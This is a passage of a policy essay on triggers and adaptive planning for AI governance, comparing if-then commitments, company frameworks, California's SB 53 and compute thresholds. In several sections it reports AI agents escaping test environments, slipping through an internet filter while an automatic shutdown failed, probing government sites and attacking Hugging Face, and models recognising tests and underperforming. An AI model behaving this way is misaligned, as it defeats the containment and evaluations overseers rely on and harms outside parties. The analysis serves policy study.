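Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, for which defense planners prepare without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend some near-term actions whatever the forecast, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems, and setting up forums for international coordination. They tie the timing of other policies to different kinds of evidence:

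| Policy area | What should guide the timing | What governments need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Dangerous capabilities that a model demonstrates, even before its release | Access to unreleased models and the skill to test them |
| Innovation and competitiveness | Nothing; support should be continuous | Research programs, trained people and computing infrastructure |
| Jobs and incomes | Observed job losses, wages and productivity | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining programs and portable benefits |

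The last column matters as much as the middle one. Officials can wait for evidence of job losses before expanding unemployment insurance, but lawmakers may need years to create the programs and find the money. Sarma and colleagues add that displacement could be too sudden and widespread for retraining to be enough. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) likewise urge Washington to identify practical steps now, because some ideas that seem unnecessary today will look urgent in hindsight.

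Sarma and colleagues give two examples of a trigger for reassessment: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise strategies that assume AGI is a long way off.

Both triggers need tighter definitions before anyone can use them. An AI system that finishes half of its multiweek projects is very different from one that finishes nearly all of them. The 50 percent figure could refer to tasks, working hours or money, so a laboratory where AI writes most of the code but people choose the experiments could report a number above or below 50 percent.

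Outsiders would also struggle to check the second trigger, because the companies that build the most advanced AI are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to share these measurements, since doing so could help competitors or attract regulation. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements or that governments arrange for them to share data.

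Signposts based on public tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and many later models scored so close together that the results hardly distinguished them. High scores can also be misleading, because a model may have seen test questions during training. Researchers found signs of this in GPT-4, which could guess missing answer options from MMLU 57 percent of the time. For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues want independent testers to keep some questions secret, write new ones regularly and compare several indicators.

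They also want frequent assessments, because annual ones would be too slow if transformative abilities arrived in the late 2020s. The year between assessments can alone add twelve months to the lead time a trigger needs.

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, but they warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because it is hard to specify a threshold in advance, agree on its significance when AI crosses it, and know what response the circumstances will require. They want the indicators to structure continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

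The same history could support planned responses. Governments may have let those milestones pass because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond. Passing an exam is also a poor test of the idea, since it harms nobody and calls for no obvious response. In the Schiphol plan, reassessment comes only after smaller planned responses. Sarma and colleagues' two triggers lead straight to reassessment, so officials would still have to decide what to do after AI reached the threshold. Their recommendation to prepare contingency plans for near-term AGI would shorten that delay, but they don't say which plan officials should use when a trigger is reached.

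They are more favorable to planned responses in security and safety. They argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, and they note that leading AI companies follow the same logic in promising stronger protections for models with specified dangerous capabilities. This view is hard to reconcile with their warning about trip wires, because those companies have committed to a response in advance.

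## If-then commitments and staged AI rules compared with Lempert's method

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is a primer on if-then commitments. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified capability, and to delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, develop the idea in 2023, and the first companies published such policies late that year. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of those companies, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

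His case for the idea resembles Lempert's for adaptive strategies. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who doubt it will ever come can accept the same commitment, because the first group expects the commitment to lead to safeguards within a few years and the second expects it to require little more than some testing.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire*, his word for a capability threshold, is a model's ability to coach a malicious non-expert well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that more than 10 percent might count as substantial. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only in ways that reliably stop users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot do both should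 neither release the model nor keep it.

Nobody can directly test whether a model could coach a weapon-maker, because volunteers would have to make weapons. Testers can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, but that is slow and expensive, so they more often give the model something easier, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions probably couldn't coach a weapon-maker, but a good score is only weak evidence that it could. Karnofsky therefore suggests starting safeguards when tests show the capability is fairly near. This buffer provides the lead time that any trigger needs, although he doesn't calculate how large it should be.

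He also limits the idea to dangers that people can foresee and prevent. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks noticing and reacting may be better than committing in advance.

### A company framework and a state law

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk when Karnofsky described it in 2024. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated high or below. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) describes High and Critical as the levels at which OpenAI's safety requirements become stricter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from research through staff use to public release.

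California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies in stages. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each such model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework with their own capability thresholds. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework. SB 53 therefore makes if-then commitments legally enforceable but leaves companies to write them.

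Mengesha connects policies like OpenAI's with RDM, signposts and triggers, and says the companies use triggers effectively internally. The part-by-part matching below goes further than Mengesha does, and other readers might match some items differently.

| Part of Lempert's method | Karnofsky's example | OpenAI in 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term action | Build tests and prepare safeguards | Train models offline and monitor them | Set up a state channel for incident reports |
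| Signpost | Results of capability tests | Capability tests and monitoring alarms | Training compute and company revenue |
| Trigger | Tests show the tripwire is near | High or Critical capability; a model reaches the internet | 10^26 operations, then $500 million a year |
| Contingent action | Add safeguards or hold the model back | Add safeguards, withhold the model or stop the run | Publish, report and follow the company's own framework |
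| Reassessment | Revise as the science of testing matures | Revise the guidelines as OpenAI learns | The state technology department recommends new definitions yearly from 2027 |
| Stress-testing | Red teams attack the safeguards | Red teams attack the containment | None for the law's own thresholds |

If-then commitments and staged AI rules resemble Lempert's method least in their stress-testing. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, can show that a safeguard fails. A robust decision making (RDM) analysis would also test whether the triggers come early enough and whether the whole plan still works in futures its writers didn't expect.

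### A compute threshold that missed strong models

Training compute looked like a good signpost because legislators could define it exactly and companies could calculate it before a run began. By December 2026, it already failed to identify some strong models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published data on how the company's models had improved. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations.

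Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had already left one serious incident outside the rules, the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The threshold may still cover the most powerful models. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes training after a model's initial run, so the company did not reach it by leaving out a stage. Another user replied that the figure applies to "most" models, so the strongest ones could have exceeded it. But a signpost that covers only the strongest models will miss those just behind them, which more people may be able to build.

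Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25. A lower number would also go out of date. Suppose developers need g times less compute each year to produce the same ability. An ability that takes 10^26 operations when a law passes will take this much t years later:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

A threshold of 10^25 would catch that ability for log 10 ÷ log g years, or about two years if g is 3 and one year if g is 10. Both rates are illustrative, but at either one legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more models that pose little danger. SB 53 helps by providing for a yearly recommendation on its definitions, but the legislature still has to act on it. A formula for lowering the threshold each year would be faster but would require one more forecast.

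In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss as another signpost. It measures how poorly a model predicts text before later training. Companies would adopt common limits on loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but showed that pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

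Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Several signposts are less likely than one to become obsolete as models improve. They can also give conflicting results, so a company or regulator needs to decide beforehand whether one bad result is enough to act on.

### Tests that change what they measure

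Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), from George Washington University, calls such dangers "reactive" risks, because a technology or the people who operate it may respond to a rule by getting around it. The paper recommends planning to cope with these risks as well as to prevent them.

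AI models can also react to being measured. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer models more often said they were in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its real ability, whereas the number of people living near Schiphol does not depend on whether the airport is counting them. In either case, the reading is too low, so the trigger comes too late.

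Karnofsky wants skilled researchers to spend time and money getting the best performance out of a model before they conclude that it lacks an ability. This helps when an ordinary prompt fails to bring out an ability, but it helps less when the model treats the exercise as a test. Measurements from daily work are harder to distort in this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first would help with the trigger that Sarma and colleagues tied to the automation of AI research, which outsiders cannot currently check.

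Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company with access like that of its own risk staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why this is needed. It examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see. The reports are also slow to appear. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the August 2026 edition covered events only up to July 15, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

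### Whether OpenAI's pauses followed a rule

OpenAI halted work on its strongest models twice in the summer and fall of 2026. The August pause was closer to an if-then commitment than the other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new precautions: the Hugging Face attack, and preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was acting on a warning before it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold, as Karnofsky's buffer calls for. But Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traced the pause to a model's escape from its test environment, so the threshold may not have been the deciding factor. OpenAI had released Astra by September 11.

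The second pause began with a failed assumption. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. The signpost and trigger worked, but the contingent action failed. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

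According to OpenAI's explanation in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had a safety case for the run, a structured argument from evidence that the risk was acceptable. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. James Dewar would have called these load-bearing assumptions. When the first one failed, OpenAI stopped the run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

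OpenAI had planned the automatic stop for the single run, but it appears to have improvised the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI made that decision on September 25, hours after disclosing other incidents involving its agents. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had added safeguards. It said it would verify that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, but it gave no score the system had to reach. The pause lasted until October 1.

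Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel provide for reassessment because planners cannot write a trigger for every surprise, so improvisation is not necessarily a fault. OpenAI also turned some of what it learned into rules. On September 28, with the pause still on, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had arranged for work to stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and for a research job's output to end within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company had still not published a rule for when one failed run should halt all the others.

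### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies may also loosen a trigger after setting it, as people get used to each warning sign and keep moving the threshold. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, a LessWrong post, identifies this danger by imagining what people might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. AI has since done so, or nearly so, and the post urges companies to pause as if they had made the promise. However, nobody did make it, and a trigger for 2020 is easy to write in hindsight.

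Competition gives companies another reason to loosen their commitments. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival without such safeguards is close to building a more capable model, because careful companies might otherwise fall behind careless ones. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's written policy has allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, though this doesn't show that Anthropic has used that permission. Mengesha regards the rule as transparent and conditional, but says it weakens protection.

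One company's use of an escape clause can also trigger another's. Suppose company A makes no commitment and builds a model nearly as good as company B's best. B invokes its clause and drops its safeguards. B is now a developer without safeguards, so company C, which was well ahead of A but only slightly ahead of B, may invoke its clause too. One careless company could release a whole industry from its commitments, even if most of the others were never close to losing to it.

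Under Safety Valve, the pollution plan in Lempert's Wonderland study, policymakers could relax the target just when people most needed protection. An AI escape clause would have a similar weakness, because it would relax protection during a close race, when companies have the least time to find mistakes. Safety Valve at least had a numerical limit on cost, whereas Karnofsky's suggested wording depends on what "close" means.

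A better clause would define what counts as a rival's lead, require public notice, and specify which safeguards stay in place whatever rivals do. Agreement among rivals would help more. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Governments could enforce such a pause, but President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China.

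### Proposals from the study of deep uncertainty

Several researchers have suggested using this way of planning in AI policy. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer described a proposal for a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. The newsletter noted that the proposal resembled if-then commitments.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, focus on how much evidence regulators should need before acting. They argue that AI harms may spread through connected systems, so the harm from waiting can multiply while the burden of acting early often grows only linearly. Regulators should therefore sometimes act on partial evidence, for example by changing a safety standard after interim red-team results without waiting for the final ones. The argument is strong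 for AI that controls water or power networks and weaker for AI that works in isolation, as they acknowledge. It also does not address early rules that are hard to reverse and grow more burdensome over time.

Kolt and colleagues examined four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four included some way to make changes, but none specified what information would prompt one. Under Lempert's method, that would count as a missing trigger. Kolt and colleagues think it may be an advantage, because detailed rules cannot cover every contingency and open-ended standards leave regulators room to respond.

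The September incident gives some support to each view. The run had to be stopped before anyone could hold a meeting, so that decision needed an automatic trigger. The decision to pause everything else involved more judgment and could take longer. Discretion is riskier when the people who hold it would lose money by using it, as an AI company would if it paused itself.

Mengesha is more concerned that organizations don't know one another's plans. Companies have triggers for separate dangers but no shared response to, say, a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory. In experiments modelled on climate agreements, people who were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped cooperating, even though they wanted to avoid the catastrophe. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would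 file dated plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. Organizations could post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on a trigger.

Bonds would answer one of the oldest doubts about adaptive strategies, that leaders will not keep their promises. But bonds would also give companies a reason to file modest promises with triggers that are hard to reach. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel choose the scenarios and set the auditing standards, and that better plans earn benefits such as access to public computing power.

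The George Washington University paper recommends making adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies and using scenario planning for extreme risks. Like Mengesha and like Kolt and colleagues, it offers principles and designs for institutions but reports no results from simulated futures. No one appears to have published an RDM stress test of a company's safety framework or of SB 53.

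### A stress test in miniature

Even a very small test can show what is missing. Take the invented regulator who needs twelve months between the trigger and the danger, which begins at a true score of 100. The regulator expects the score to rise by 3 points a month and sets the trigger at a measured score of 64. Now let the growth rate vary, and let the test read too low because the model recognises it. The table gives the months left once the measured score reaches 64:

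| True growth per month | Accurate test | Test reads 10% low | Test reads 20% low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 18 | 14.4 | 10 |
| 3 points | 12 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 points | 9 | 7.2 | 5 |

The plan gives enough time in only three of the nine futures. If the regulator lowers the trigger to 40, the plan works in all nine, but when growth is slow and the test is accurate, companies start work on safeguards 18 months sooner than they need to. The regulator can instead keep the trigger at 64, take readings every month instead of every six, and decide in one month instead of two. The lead time then falls to six months, and the plan works in eight of the nine futures. It still fails when growth is fastest and the test reads 20 percent low, so the regulator would need further signposts for growth and test error.
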